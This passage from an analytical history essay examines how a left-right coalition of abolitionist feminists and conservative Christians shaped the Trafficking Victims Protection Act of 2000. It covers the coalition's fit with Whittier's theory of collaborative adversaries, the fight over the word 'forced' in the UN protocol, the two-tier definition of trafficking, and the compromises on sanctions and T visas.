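| **Work toward a shared goal** | Coalition | Pragmatic coalition | Collaborative adversarial movements |
| **No direct interaction** | Spillover | Disengaged | Détente |
| **Work against each other** | Niche competitors | Pragmatic opponents | Opposing movements |

Spillover means that movements influence each other without acting together, and niche competitors are rival organizations within one movement. The two feminist camps that disagreed over prostitution were probably niche competitors, though they were more hostile than the term implies, since each accused the other of abandoning women.

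Whittier focuses on collaborative adversarial relationships, in which movements want the same thing on one issue but oppose each other's wider aims. Their supporters may see any cooperation as siding with the enemy, so leaders use what Whittier calls distancing strategies. They hide direct contact, campaign in different places, or work through different politicians. In her account, such movements do not build a structure to coordinate their work, and they seldom share resources.

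Whittier draws three predictions from this. The relationship is unstable and unlikely to end on good terms. It damages participants' reputations within their own movements and can split those movements. Its results usually favor the side with more power and better-placed allies. She thinks such a relationship can become a true coalition only if the participants change their beliefs, break with their own movements, or both. Without such changes, it may still last if the issue remains unresolved.

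### The campaign against pornography

Whittier based the theory on the feminist and conservative campaigns against pornography in the 1980s, which other scholars had often cited as the one coalition to form across an ideological divide. She read congressional hearings, Supreme Court briefs, the activists' publications, and archives that included their letters.

Conservatives objected that pornography encouraged lust and sex outside marriage. Feminists in groups such as Women Against Pornography argued that it taught men to see women as less than human and so promoted rape. The two sides protested separately, and neither publicized the other's protests. Feminists led tours of red-light districts, while conservatives picketed 7-Eleven stores for selling *Playboy* and similar magazines.

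They came closer in 1983, when the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and let women sue the people who made or sold it. Conservatives hoped this approach would avoid the constitutional free speech limits on ordinary obscenity law. In Minneapolis, feminists campaigned for the ordinance with almost no conservatives involved. The council passed it, but the mayor vetoed it.

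In Indianapolis, by contrast, the sponsor was Beulah Coughenour, a Republican councilwoman who opposed feminism, and the local Moral Majority, a conservative Christian organization, brought its members to a crucial vote. Local feminist groups stayed away, and MacKinnon was the only feminist involved. She helped word the ordinance, testified and found witnesses, but she did not lobby individual council members, some of whom took her for a conservative. Coughenour told a journalist that working with radical feminists was "very dangerous" because she was "a world apart" from them. MacKinnon had to defend herself to other feminists for years. The council passed the ordinance, and the federal courts struck it down.

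In national politics the two sides shared even less. Whittier counted 13 witnesses from each movement in congressional hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991. Twelve of the conservatives represented organizations, compared with four of the feminists, and only one hearing included witnesses from both movements. For a few years conservatives borrowed the feminist argument that pornography harms women, but they asked for stricter enforcement of obscenity law, which the feminists opposed. The Reagan administration granted the conservatives' request. By the end of the decade, the feminists were isolated from both the conservatives and most of the women's movement.

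### Where the trafficking campaign fits

Whittier lists human trafficking among the issues that bring collaborative adversaries together but does not examine it. Because she did not build her theory on this case, it is a useful test. Some of the same people took part in the campaigns against both pornography and trafficking. Steinem lobbied council members in Minneapolis, and Leidholdt testified to the Senate as a leader of Women Against Pornography in 1984. Both signed the letter to Wellstone fifteen years later.

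| | Against pornography, 1980s | Against trafficking, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Organizations** | No coordination | Equality Now in the Initiative with Concerned Women for America and Colson's group; most feminist groups outside |
| **Leaders** | Occasional, hidden contact | Continuing contact through Horowitz, Lederer and others |
| **Arguments** | Conservatives borrowed some feminist language | Both wings said consent should not matter |
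| **Public action** | Separate | Some joint events, but separate letters |
| **Legislation** | One ordinance, then rival policies | One bill |
| **Political allies** | Mostly separate | Representative Smith for both wings |
| **Wider aims** | Opposed | Opposed |

On most of these points the trafficking campaign was closer to a coalition than Whittier's case was. It had people whose job was to coordinate it, which she says such relationships lack, and an organization with members from both sides. Both wings supported the bill through to the vote, and WORLD noted that Equality Now favored the legislation of the "pro-life Republican Chris Smith". But their joint public activity was modest. Survivors told their stories at the Initiative's rally in March 2000, but Religion News Service reported no speaker from a large feminist organization.

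Whittier's later article *How Emotions Shape Feminist Coalitions* suggests why this might matter. It argues that a joint event can strengthen the bond between partners if it reflects the emotional style of all of them, and weaken it if it doesn't. An event built around survivors' testimony probably suited both wings better than a prayer meeting or a feminist march would have.

The partners still kept their distance. Whittier would expect the separate letters, the public rebuke of Colson, and the feminists' repeated assurances that they did not oppose the Clintons in general. But Horowitz publicized the alliance. The New Republic's *The Trump Administration Finally Broke the Anti-Trafficking Movement* quotes him boasting in 2002 of "Gloria Steinem and Chuck Colson together". MacKinnon had needed the Indianapolis council to overlook how odd her presence was, whereas Horowitz presented the odd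 pairing to Congress as proof that nobody could object to the bill. The same pairing could therefore embarrass the partners and still help the person who connected them.

The coalition largely held together after the law passed, contrary to Whittier's prediction that the allies would drift back into opposition. The Salvation Army's *Maiden tribute story* reports that the organization took over leadership of the Initiative, which was still a partnership of religious, human rights and women's organizations. Christianity Today's *Group wants to add pimping to anti trafficking bill* (2007) reports that Concerned Women for America, the Salvation Army and Equality Now were jointly lobbying the House Judiciary Committee that year, with support from Steinem and Southern Baptist leaders. Twenty years after the law passed, The New Republic described the coalition as having stayed largely intact.

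The anti-trafficking campaigners had a law that Congress needed to renew every few years, which gave them a regular reason to cooperate, while the anti-pornography campaigners lost their only shared proposal in court. This is a better explanation for why only the anti-trafficking relationship lasted than Whittier's point that a relationship can last because its issue remains unresolved, since the issue of pornography was never settled either. The group that lasted was also narrower than the one that won the law in 2000. As moderates left, the remaining members agreed more closely about prostitution, and ordinary coalitions rest on that kind of agreement.

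The damage to reputations is harder to measure. Lederer may have lost some feminist support because of the alliance, but abolitionists and other feminists had been fighting each other since the pornography campaigns, so the alliance cannot fully explain the abolitionists' isolation. Leidholdt and Steinem had already been accused of siding with the right in the 1980s, so the same accusation may have hurt them less. The leaders of NOW and Planned Parenthood had more to lose, and they kept a greater distance by signing letters and leaving the organizing to Equality Now. Many on the left may not have known about the alliance. After the law passed, a critical article in the left-wing magazine The Nation reported that the pact was still "under most progressives' radar".

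Whittier's *Frenemies* (2018), a book on feminists, conservatives and sexual violence, classes the alliance behind the 1994 Violence Against Women Act as "ambivalent" rather than adversarial. In *Prof. Whittier* (2019), a Smith College profile, she explains that the two sides found common ground on domestic violence only after both accepted it as a criminal justice issue. The trafficking campaign resembles that alliance more than the alliance against pornography. Feminists and evangelicals both wanted long sentences for traffickers, and neither had to accept the other's reasons.

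The prediction that results favor the stronger side holds better for the years after 2000 than for the law itself. By the time The Nation's writer judged that the pact had served evangelicals well but turned "Faustian" for feminists, conservative Christians had an ally in the White House. In 2000 neither wing had one, and both had to accept a law that covered more than the sex trade. The Clinton administration and Senator Wellstone insisted on including forced labor, and they had the votes and the veto to secure it.

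## Agreeing on a definition of trafficking

The coalition's members could avoid discussing prostitution among themselves, but their law had to define trafficking. The drafters therefore had to decide whether a man who recruits a willing adult for prostitution is a trafficker. Diplomats negotiating the UN protocol in Vienna faced the same question and argued mainly over the word "forced".

### Why the word "forced" mattered

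The Clinton administration counted only coerced or deceived people as victims of trafficking. *Trafficking in Women and Children* (2002), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reproduces the administration's definition, which covered "all acts involved in the transport, harboring, or sale of persons" if the trafficker used coercion, force, kidnapping, deception or fraud to place people in forced labor or services, such as "forced prostitution" or domestic servitude. The definition excluded a man who recruited a willing adult for a brothel abroad and took half her earnings.

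The protocol was a treaty, so its definition of trafficking would bind every government that joined. If the definition covered all prostitution, the Netherlands, which had legalized prostitution, would have to prosecute brothel owners and would probably refuse to join. If it covered only forced prostitution, the protocol would not require governments to pursue a pimp whose victim appeared to have agreed.

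According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the wider definition also argued that traffickers would otherwise force their victims to claim they had consented. Opponents thought the wider definition would keep governments from reaching agreement and acting against the major traffickers. Both could be right, since abolitionists were worried about court cases and their opponents about negotiations.

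### The letters of January 2000

Abolitionists expected the negotiators to vote on the definition on January 17, 2000. The feminists whom Equality Now had recruited, including Steinem and Ireland, wrote to both Clintons and Secretary of State Albright. Baptist Press, the Southern Baptist Convention's news service, quotes their objection that the administration's wording would miss "some of the most common methods of sex trafficking". They meant cases where recruiters exploit a family's poverty to obtain a woman's "consent" to her own sale.

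On January 7 six conservatives wrote to Hillary Clinton because they believed that the President's Interagency Council on Women had shaped the policy. They were Land, Colson, Bill Bright of Campus Crusade for Christ, the Harvard law professor Mary Ann Glendon, Diane Knippers of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, and the Heritage Foundation's Kay Cole James. They accused the administration of assuming that voluntary prostitution was "a legitimate career option for women". According to Religion News Service's *Conservative Leaders Oppose U.S. Position on Sex Trafficking* (2000), they also warned that governments would be unable to prosecute international traffickers without proving force, and that a similar rule would protect hard-core pornographers.

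The feminists described the problem with the American definition more accurately than the conservatives did. The definition covered fraud and deception as well as force, so the conservatives were wrong that prosecutors would always have to prove force. But it left out recruiters who rely on a woman's poverty without lying to her.

In their *Wall Street Journal* column of January 10, Colson and Bennett argued that the administration would shift attention from the profiteers "to the supposed state of mind of the victimized women". Raymond objected to consent tests on much the same grounds, and many abolitionist feminists would have agreed on this point. But Colson and Bennett also called the administration "deeply corrupt" and drew attention to the role of Hillary Clinton, who was running for the Senate in New York. According to Christianity Today, Equality Now called the column "an outrageous,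 cynical exploitation of the serious issue of sex trafficking" and accused the two men of trying to manipulate feminist leaders as a ploy against Clinton.

Loar recalled in HuffPost's *How the U.S. Came to Fight Human Trafficking* that the *New York Post* joined the criticism with the headline "Hillary's Hooker Panel" and named her and two colleagues as promoters of prostitution. She told ADST that the critics were still distorting the American position.

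Her office replied on January 18 with a fact sheet, the State Department's *UN Trafficking Treaty* (2000). It stated that the administration opposed prostitution in all its forms, that the draft would leave the 1949 convention intact, and that a final text was at least eight months away. Loar's office listed its own supporters, including Charlotte Bunch of the Center for Women's Global Leadership and Reagan Ralph of Human Rights Watch. It also argued that a protocol limited to the sex industry would abandon victims of domestic servitude and sweatshop labor and lose the support of many countries.

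A day later, Hillary Clinton (2000) described three American prosecutions in her newspaper column, *Talking It Over*, only one of which concerned the sex trade. Traffickers had forced Mexican teenagers into prostitution in Florida and the Carolinas, held Thai women in California sweatshops, and made deaf Mexicans peddle trinkets in New York.

These replies adequately answered Land, who had told his radio audience that the United States was "arguing for legalized prostitution", because a treaty against forced prostitution leaves every country free to ban other prostitution too. Neither reply answered the feminists' point about recruiters who exploit poverty. Baptist Press later reported that the White House had signaled no change of position. Cizik thought that losing the argument over the UN language would only help the bill in Congress.

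### What the UN protocol adopted

The final protocol of November 2000 lists "the exploitation of the prostitution of others" among the purposes of trafficking but does not define the phrase. It does not use the term "forced prostitution". Governments recorded in notes on the negotiations that each country could keep its own approach to prostitution. The means of trafficking listed in the protocol include the abuse of "a position of vulnerability" as well as force and fraud. If a trafficker has used any of the listed means, the victim's consent is irrelevant.

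An abolitionist could argue that the protocol covers nearly all pimping because poverty is a position of vulnerability. A Dutch official could reply that a licensed brothel owner who uses none of the listed means is not a trafficker. Fudge (2025), in *From White Slavery to Human Trafficking*, argues that the negotiators kept the definition broad to accommodate these disagreements and get the protocol adopted quickly, but that this breadth created legal instability.

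### From rival bills to one

Congress had its own dispute over the definition, at first more about forced labor than about force. In March 1999 Senator Wellstone and Representative Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced bills against trafficking of every kind. According to ProPublica's page *H.R.1238*, Slaughter's bill defined trafficking as using deception, coercion, debt bondage, threats of force or abuse of authority to recruit, move, buy, sell or harbor a person.

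In March 1999, Chris Smith and Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, introduced their own bill, the *Freedom From Sexual Trafficking Act of 1999*, which covered only the sex trade. It defined sexual trafficking as taking a person across an international border for commercial sex, if the person was under 18 or was taken by "fraud, force, or coercion". It described "consensual sexual activity" as a far less serious offense. Smith, the coalition's main sponsor in the House, drew much the same line between forced and voluntary prostitution that his allies Land and Colson would denounce ten months later.

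At the House hearing of September 14, 1999, Smith explained why he wanted a narrower scope. He called the forcible sex trade "commercial rape" and wanted to punish it as severely as rape, with sentences up to life. He argued that such penalties would not suit a law about working conditions in legitimate industries. He also thought that a bill limited to sex trafficking would win wider support, and he offered to work on other abuses later.

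Cynthia McKinney of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had answered part of this argument in August, when the panel approved Smith's bill. She noted that traffickers also sell people into sweatshops and domestic servitude, often to employers who abuse them sexually (House Committee on International Relations, *H.R. 1356, The Freedom From Sexual Trafficking Act of 1999*, 1999). Smith was comparing rape with bad working conditions, while McKinney was talking about slavery. At the September hearing she gave the example of a master who brings in a servant, takes away her passport, underpays her and sexually exploits her, and she doubted that Smith's bill fully covered this. But she agreed with him that no bill covering every form of trafficking could realistically pass.

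Less than two months later, on November 8, Smith introduced H.R. 3244, the *Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 1999*, with Sam Gejdenson, a Connecticut Democrat, as his leading partner. Kaptur, Slaughter and McKinney also signed on, so the House sponsors of both rival approaches now backed the same bill. It covered forced labor as well as the sex trade.

Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas partly credit the pragmatic coalition for the inclusion of labor victims. One of its members remembered "a lot of squabbling" over whether the law would cover prostitution alone or "labor and prostitution", and called this the point "where the crack in the wall started". Smith probably also saw that Democrats and the administration would insist on including labor victims.

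The Senate moved toward the House's emphasis on sex trafficking. The stated purpose of Wellstone's *Comprehensive Antitrafficking in Persons Act of 1999*, introduced in early November, did not single out any industry. In April 2000 he introduced a new bill that used H.R. 3244's wording, "especially into the sex trade", to describe the trafficking it would combat. Wellstone had accepted that sex trafficking would come first, while Smith had agreed to include labor trafficking.

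| | Scope | Force, fraud or coercion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slaughter, H.R. 1238** | All trafficking | Required, with debt bondage and abuse of authority as alternatives |
| **Smith and Kaptur, H.R. 1356** | Sex trade, across borders only | Required for adults |
| **Smith and Gejdenson, H.R. 3244** | Sex trade and forced labor | Not required for "sex trafficking"; required for severe forms, except with minors in the sex trade |

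H.R. 3244 was the first of these bills to contain the two-tier definition. It defined sex trafficking without mentioning force, then created a narrower category, "severe forms of trafficking in persons". The House Committee on the Judiciary's April 2000 report, *Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000*, kept both definitions.

### The definitions in the statute

Congress enacted the TVPA as the first part of the *Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act of 2000*. The TVPA defined "sex trafficking" as recruiting, harboring, transporting, providing or obtaining a person "for the purpose of a commercial sex act", meaning any sex act for which anyone gives or receives something of value. Congress later added patronizing and soliciting a person to the definition. The definition applies even if an adult consents, and it doesn't require crossing a border.

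"Severe forms of trafficking in persons" cover two situations:

- **Sex:** sex trafficking in which "force, fraud, or coercion" induces the commercial sex act, or in which the person performing it is under 18.
- **Labor:** recruiting, harboring, transporting, providing or obtaining a person for labor or services by force, fraud or coercion, in order to subject them to involuntary servitude, peonage, debt bondage or slavery. Peonage is forced work to pay off a debt. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges work against a debt, but the employer does not fairly credit its value or sets no limit on the work.

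Coercion includes threats of serious harm or physical restraint, schemes meant to make a person fear them, and abuse of the legal process. An employer who threatens to have a worker deported for quitting may therefore be using coercion. The abolitionists lost on the question of poverty, which is not coercion by itself because someone has to make the threat or devise the scheme.

Accounts of the law often get these definitions wrong. Christianity Today reported in March 2000 that the bill defined sex trafficking as "coercion and transportation", but the definition in H.R. 3244 required neither. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas write that force, fraud or coercion "must have been used" in severe forms, which leaves out minors in the sex trade. The broad definition also did not make it a federal crime to recruit a consenting adult for prostitution.

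Congress attached nearly all of the law's practical consequences to severe forms of trafficking. The law's new sex trafficking offense covers only children and people whom traffickers control by force, fraud or coercion. The State Department judges foreign governments by their efforts against severe forms. Only victims of severe forms can get the special visa or qualify for public benefits on the same terms as refugees.

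The statute also has a wider term, "victim of trafficking", for anyone subjected to either sex trafficking or a severe form of trafficking. Congress used it when it authorized aid programs abroad and some grants for victim services at home. Later amendments renumbered the definitions without correcting the cross-references, so the current definition of "victim of trafficking" cites paragraphs on government standards and foreign aid, though the intended meaning is still clear.

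The definition of severe forms of trafficking also became narrower between H.R. 3244 and the final law. The original bill required only that force, fraud or deception bring about "any act or event contributing to" the commercial sex act. A false offer of a waitressing job could therefore qualify, even if the woman later agreed to prostitution. The final law requires that force, fraud or coercion induce the sex act itself. The drafters also dropped a clause that would have treated very harsh or degrading working conditions as evidence of coercion.

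### Four cases

The table shows how the law applies to four people, with the maximum penalties as of 2000. The last column assumes that the victim is a foreigner in the United States.

| Case | Sex trafficking? | Severe form? | Trafficker | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pimp threatens an **adult** into prostitution | Yes | Yes | Up to life in prison | Refugee-level benefits and possible visa, generally on condition of helping investigators |
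| A recruiter takes a **consenting adult** to a brothel | Yes | No | No new federal crime; older prostitution laws may apply | Neither the benefits nor the visa |
| A pimp recruits a **16-year-old** who agrees | Yes | Yes | Up to 20 years, or life if he uses force, fraud or coercion | Refugee-level benefits without having to help investigators; possible visa |
| A farmer holds a **worker** by threats | No | Yes | Up to 20 years, or life in the gravest cases | Same as for the coerced adult |

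The allies disagreed about adults who consent to prostitution. The act defines recruiting them as sex trafficking but attaches almost no consequences to it. Prosecutors may still charge the recruiters under the Mann Act or state laws against pimping, as they could before 2000.

Until the 16-year-old turns 18, the prosecutor needs no evidence of force. After that, the same arrangement is a severe form of trafficking only if someone forces, deceives or coerces her. Raymond had objected to this cutoff.

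Farm workers gain the most from the decision to include labor in the definition. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Kozminski*, a case about two intellectually disabled men working on a Michigan farm, that the federal ban on involuntary servitude covered only physical or legal coercion. Congress cited this ruling in the TVPA's findings as a reason to act, because employers can also hold people by other means. A farmer who keeps a worker by convincing him that his family will suffer if he leaves can now be guilty of a serious federal crime.

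The law has no broad tier for labor. If the farmer hires a willing worker for miserable wages and lets him quit, that is not trafficking, although he may be breaking labor laws. If a brothel owner does the same with a willing adult, it is sex trafficking. Sex-worker-rights feminists wanted the law to treat the two alike. They won this in the main penalties and protections, but not in what the law calls trafficking.

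### "That or nothing"

Some of Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas's interviewees said a member of the left–right coalition had proposed the two tiers to appease the liberal feminists. Another member said some groups in the coalition did not want the compromise, "but it was clear to me that it was that or nothing". While H.R. 3244 was pending, some feminists urged Smith to redraft it, partly because they feared that traffickers whose acts were not "severe" would go free.

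She was probably right. Any bill needed Clinton's signature, and his officials had kept defending the line between forced and voluntary prostitution through weeks of public attack. Even Smith's first bill had required force, fraud or coercion in cases involving adults. There is little sign that Congress would have voted to imprison people as traffickers for recruiting consenting adults into prostitution, or to give those adults visas.

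The compromise was a concession compared with what committed abolitionists wanted, because they gave up the penalties. But it also gave them a definition of sex trafficking in which consent is irrelevant, which Smith's first bill lacked. The conservatives' letter of January 7 shows that they thought this gain worth having. Its signers attacked the administration for restricting the UN protocol to forced prostitution, but in the same letter they urged Hillary Clinton to support H.R. 3244, which restricted its main penalties in nearly the same way.

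The compromise gave victims of forced labor the same main protections as victims of forced prostitution, and it let prosecutors bring cases without proving force when the person sold for sex was a child. Police and prosecutors could apply these rules without deciding whether prostitution is inherently exploitative.

The Act did not settle whether prostitution is trafficking. Abolitionists could cite its definition of sex trafficking as evidence that Congress agreed with them, and their opponents could cite its penalties. Chuang writes in *Rescuing Trafficking from Ideological Capture* that what counts as trafficking was still "hotly contested" a decade after the United States and the UN adopted their definitions.

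The two-tier definition also let a later Congress extend penalties or benefits to cases involving consenting adults by changing a few words, because the statute already contained a broad definition. Abolitionists eventually asked Congress to remove the force requirement.

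## Getting the bill through Congress

Chris Smith's bill, H.R. 3244, became law in October 2000, almost a year after he introduced it. Its two-tier definition of trafficking partly satisfied both sides of the prostitution dispute, so the hardest bargaining in Congress was over foreign aid and immigration. The Clinton administration opposed automatic sanctions on governments that tolerated trafficking. Republicans who wanted less immigration objected to letting many victims stay in the United States.

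The bill eventually had 37 cosponsors, according to the Library of Congress' *Bill Summary & Status*. The House passed its version by voice vote on May 9, 2000, and the Senate passed a different one by unanimous consent on July 27. Leaders use both procedures for bills they expect almost nobody to oppose. Conferees, the negotiators from the two chambers, then had to agree on one text.

### Sanctions on foreign governments

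Horowitz's coalition had fought for penalties against foreign governments in the religious freedom campaign, and Smith's trafficking bill relied on the same kind of pressure. The version that the House Judiciary Committee sent to the floor in April 2000 required the State Department to list every government that failed to meet minimum standards against trafficking. From fiscal year 2002, the president would have to stop nonhumanitarian aid to those governments and tell American representatives at the International Monetary Fund and the development banks to oppose most loans to them. He could exempt a government only by telling Congress that it now met the standards or that continuing the aid was in the national interest.

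The president could waive these sanctions but would have to justify every exception to Congress each year. Because the bill had a single list, a poor country that was trying to improve would face the same penalty as one whose police ran brothels.

Clinton's officials preferred to work with foreign governments. His 1998 directive had told American diplomats to develop a joint strategy with Ukraine, and threatening to cut Ukraine's aid would have made that harder. The National Council of Churches had also objected to aid cuts because it feared they would hurt poor women.

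The Senate's bill gave the president more penalties to choose from, including bans on arms sales and limits on exports, but did not require him to use any. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 3244* (2000) explains the conferees' compromise. They kept the House's requirement to cut aid or issue a waiver, but only for governments that neither met the standards nor made significant efforts to do so, which they expected to be a "small number of truly egregious offenders". They also exempted trade-related aid and delayed the requirement until 2003 to give governments time to act.

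The president's power to waive sanctions also grew. He could now waive them in whole or in part, either in the national interest or because the aid would help fight trafficking. He had to waive them where a cutoff would significantly harm vulnerable people, including women and children. This requirement largely answered the churches' objection.

The administration therefore gave up very little control over foreign aid. But it had to publish a judgment on other governments every year, including friendly ones, and explain to Congress what it would do about the worst ones. For a government that cared about its reputation, the judgment could matter more than the aid.

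### Visas for victims

H.R. 3244 created the T visa, which lets a trafficking victim from abroad stay and work in the United States and can lead to permanent residence after three years. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee's immigration subcommittee, thought the original terms were too generous. On the morning of the committee's vote in April, he and Charles Canady, a Florida Republican, agreed on stricter terms.

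The committee's report gives their reasoning. Tens of thousands of migrants paid smugglers every year and then worked long hours to clear the debt. If they could all claim to be trafficking victims, the visa would become "a general amnesty" and would encourage more smuggling. The committee therefore limited the visa to 5,000 victims a year and told immigration officials not to let people above the limit wait in the country for the next year's visas. A victim also had to:

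- be in the United States because a trafficker had brought her there;
- be under 15, or have been forced or deceived without ever having agreed voluntarily to the arrangement;
- have met any reasonable request to help investigators, unless she was under 15;
- have good reason to fear severe retribution at home, or face extreme hardship there in connection with the trafficking.

Thirteen Democrats signed a dissent, printed with the report as minority views. They called the bill a "modest improvement over current law" and gave examples of victims its conditions might exclude. A girl sold by traffickers to a brothel in Mexico who then escaped across the border would get no visa, because no trafficker had brought her to the United States. Five Latvian women had agreed to work as exotic dancers in Chicago for $60,000 a year. After they arrived, their employer took their passports and threatened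 their lives, and the Democrats feared that the women's initial agreement would disqualify them. Abolitionist feminists had made much the same objection to consent tests, but these were liberal Democrats arguing about immigration.

The Democrats also attacked the limit. A Central Intelligence Agency report had estimated that traffickers brought as many as 50,000 women and children into the country each year. Even if that was seven or eight times too high, they argued, there would be more than 5,000 victims. The subcommittee had held no hearing on the bill, and they said the majority had offered no evidence for its number. Their arithmetic was also weak, because it assumed that nearly every victim would come forward and qualify. In the early years officials granted far fewer than 5,000 visas a year, which suggests that the conditions kept out more people than the limit did.

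Lamar Smith's worry about false claims had some basis, since a smuggling debt can look like debt bondage from the outside. The Democrats replied that hardly anyone would falsely claim to be a victim of sexual slavery, which seems too trusting. Their better argument was that immigration law already punished fraud. An adult applicant would also have to help investigators, who could check her story.

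The committee voted on two Democratic amendments. John Conyers of Michigan, its senior Democrat, proposed letting the attorney general exceed the limit for humanitarian reasons. Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas proposed letting relatives join a victim without proof of extreme hardship. Both amendments lost 14 to 16 on straight party-line votes.

The Senate's bill had no limit on visas, but the conferees kept the limit of 5,000. They removed the condition that the victim had never agreed to the arrangement, so someone who had willingly paid a smuggler could now qualify if she later became a victim of severe trafficking. As Jackson Lee had urged, the conferees also dropped the rule that the victim's hardship be connected to the trafficking, but they required more serious hardship than before.

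| | House bill | Senate bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visas per year** | 5,000 | No limit | 5,000 |
| **Danger or hardship at home** | Severe retribution, or extreme hardship connected with the trafficking | Hardship need not be connected with the trafficking | Extreme hardship "involving unusual and severe harm" |
| **Victim's young children** | May come with her | Only to avoid extreme hardship | Only to avoid extreme hardship |
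| **Victim's right to sue the trafficker** | Yes | No | No |
| **Governments below the standards** | President must cut aid or issue a waiver | President may act | Cut or waiver for the worst offenders, from 2003 |

Though more generous than the House on some provisions, the Senate was stricter about victims' children, and its view prevailed. The conferees said that 5,000 visas would be enough for every genuine victim who met the conditions, and that Congress could raise the limit if it proved too low. In the same act, Congress stated that traffickers bring about 50,000 women and children into the country each year.

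### One report, several laws

The conferees finished on October 5, 2000, a month before the presidential and congressional elections. The trafficking bill was now the first of three parts. The second renewed the Violence Against Women Act (VAWA), the 1994 law that pays for shelters, police training and other measures against domestic violence and sexual assault. The third combined smaller bills, including one that helped Americans collect court judgments against Iran and Cuba for terrorism and another that let states sue in federal court over illegal shipments of alcohol.

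The third part also contained Aimee's Law, named for a student whom a paroled murderer had killed. It applies when someone convicted of murder, rape or a similar sexual offense in one state later commits such a crime in another. If the first state gave unusually short sentences for the original crime, or released the offender before he had served 85 percent of his term, it loses federal crime-fighting money, which goes to the second state to cover the cost of catching, trying and imprisoning him.

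In remarks in the Congressional Record's *Violence Against Women Act and Trafficking Victims Protection Act*, Senator Paul Wellstone thanked Sam Brownback, a conservative Kansas Republican, for working closely with him on the trafficking bill. He said he hoped the report would reach the Senate floor, and added that "pray" might not be too strong a word. Their partnership in the Senate resembled the one Horowitz had arranged outside it.

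The House approved the conference report on October 6. In the Senate, Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican, raised a point of order (a claim that a measure breaks the chamber's rules) against Aimee's Law. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute (2000) reports that the presiding officer rejected it and that Thompson appealed to the full Senate, which upheld the ruling 90 to 5. If he had won, he could have blocked the whole report, including the trafficking provisions, just before the elections. The Senate then passed the report 95 to 0 on October 11.

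VAWA dominated much of the Senate debate that day. Charles Schumer of New York spoke about battered women and the money his state had received. Tom Harkin of Iowa praised the act, then demanded a vote on the stalled judicial nomination of Bonnie Campbell, who ran the Justice Department's violence against women office. He and Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, argued about her and about how the Senate had treated earlier nominees. Shortly before the vote, according to the Congressional Record, Brownback asked for five minutes to speak on "the sex trafficking bill". Its conservative supporters still thought of it that way, although it also covered forced labor on farms and in sweatshops.

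### What the law created

The TVPA made forced labor, trafficking people into forced labor, and severe forms of sex trafficking separate federal crimes. The sex trafficking offense also covers people who knowingly profit from the venture. Taking or hiding a victim's passport in the course of such crimes carries up to five years in prison. For older crimes such as peonage and involuntary servitude, Congress raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 20 years, and allowed life if the victim died or if the crime included kidnapping or aggravated sexual abuse.

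Courts must also order convicted traffickers to pay their victims. The amount includes the greater of what the trafficker earned from the victim's work and what she would have earned under minimum wage and overtime law. A woman whom a pimp held for a year can therefore claim the money he made from her. But she could not sue him under the new law, because the conferees left out the House's provision allowing such suits.

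To receive the same benefits as refugees, adult victims of severe forms of trafficking first needed a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services that they were willing to help investigators. The law also provides for medical care, protection from traffickers and suitable accommodation for victims in federal custody, as far as practicable. The House had wanted regulations stating that victims "shall not be jailed, fined, or otherwise penalized" for having been trafficked. The conferees dropped this, reasoning that existing criminal law already protected people who acted under duress. The act instead contains a nonbinding finding that victims should not suffer inappropriate punishment for offenses such as using false documents.

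The State Department's yearly report, which became the TIP Report, sorts governments into three lists: those that meet the minimum standards, those that do not but are making significant efforts, and those that do neither. The standards have four parts:

1. A government should ban severe forms of trafficking and punish them.
2. It should punish sex trafficking by force, or of children, as severely as grave crimes such as rape.
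3. Its penalties for all severe forms should be strong enough to deter.
4. It should make serious and sustained efforts to eliminate them.

The State Department considers seven factors when judging the fourth standard, including whether a government prosecutes traffickers, protects victims and pursues corrupt officials. It must also consider a country's resources, so a poor country can avoid the lowest list without matching a rich one. Because the standards concern severe forms of trafficking, a country with legal brothels could meet them, and the Netherlands did not have to change its prostitution laws to do so. The law requires the department to grade foreign governments but not the United States.

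Congress authorized about $95 million for all this over fiscal years 2001 and 2002. After that it would have to renew the funding.

### Who gained and who gave way

| | Got | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative Christians** | Long sentences for sex traffickers; yearly judgment of foreign governments | A law about the sex trade alone; firm sanctions |
| **Abolitionist feminists** | A definition of sex trafficking that ignores consent; VAWA renewal | New penalties for recruiting consenting adults |
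| **Liberal Democrats** | Protection for victims of forced labor; VAWA renewal | Unlimited visas; easier entry for victims' families |
| **Clinton administration** | Force, fraud or coercion as the test in adult cases; broad power to waive sanctions | Freedom to stay silent about friendly governments |
| **Immigration restrictionists** | The 5,000 limit; a stricter hardship test | A new route to permanent residence |

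The last two groups were outside the left–right coalition, yet they did better than some of its members. Either could have stopped the bill or delayed it past the election, and the coalition needed their consent more than they needed the bill. The abolitionists had the least bargaining power because they wanted the law more than almost anyone and had no other way to get it.

### What explains the margin

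Smith thought the breadth of the bill's support did much to explain its progress. He told the House that "people like Chuck Colson and Gloria Steinem" had endorsed it, and he also named the conservative Family Research Council, Equality Now, the Religious Action Center of Reform Judaism and the National Association of Evangelicals. He thanked Lederer for the research, Horowitz for supporting the effort "from day one", and the staff members who had worked on the bill, Joseph Rees for the Republicans and David Abramowitz for the Democrats. His remarks appear in *Conference Report on H. R. 3244* (2000), from the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a US government body concerned with human rights.

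He called the bill "pro-woman, pro-child, pro-human rights, pro-family values, and anti-crime". In describing its contents, he mentioned only force, fraud, slavery and the sale of children, and left out the definition that also covered consenting adults. Legislators could therefore support the bill for conflicting reasons. Connie Morella, a Maryland Republican, said the vote sent a message that "women's minds and bodies are their own", according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. Supporters of abortion rights often use similar language, and Smith, the bill's chief sponsor, was one of their leading opponents.

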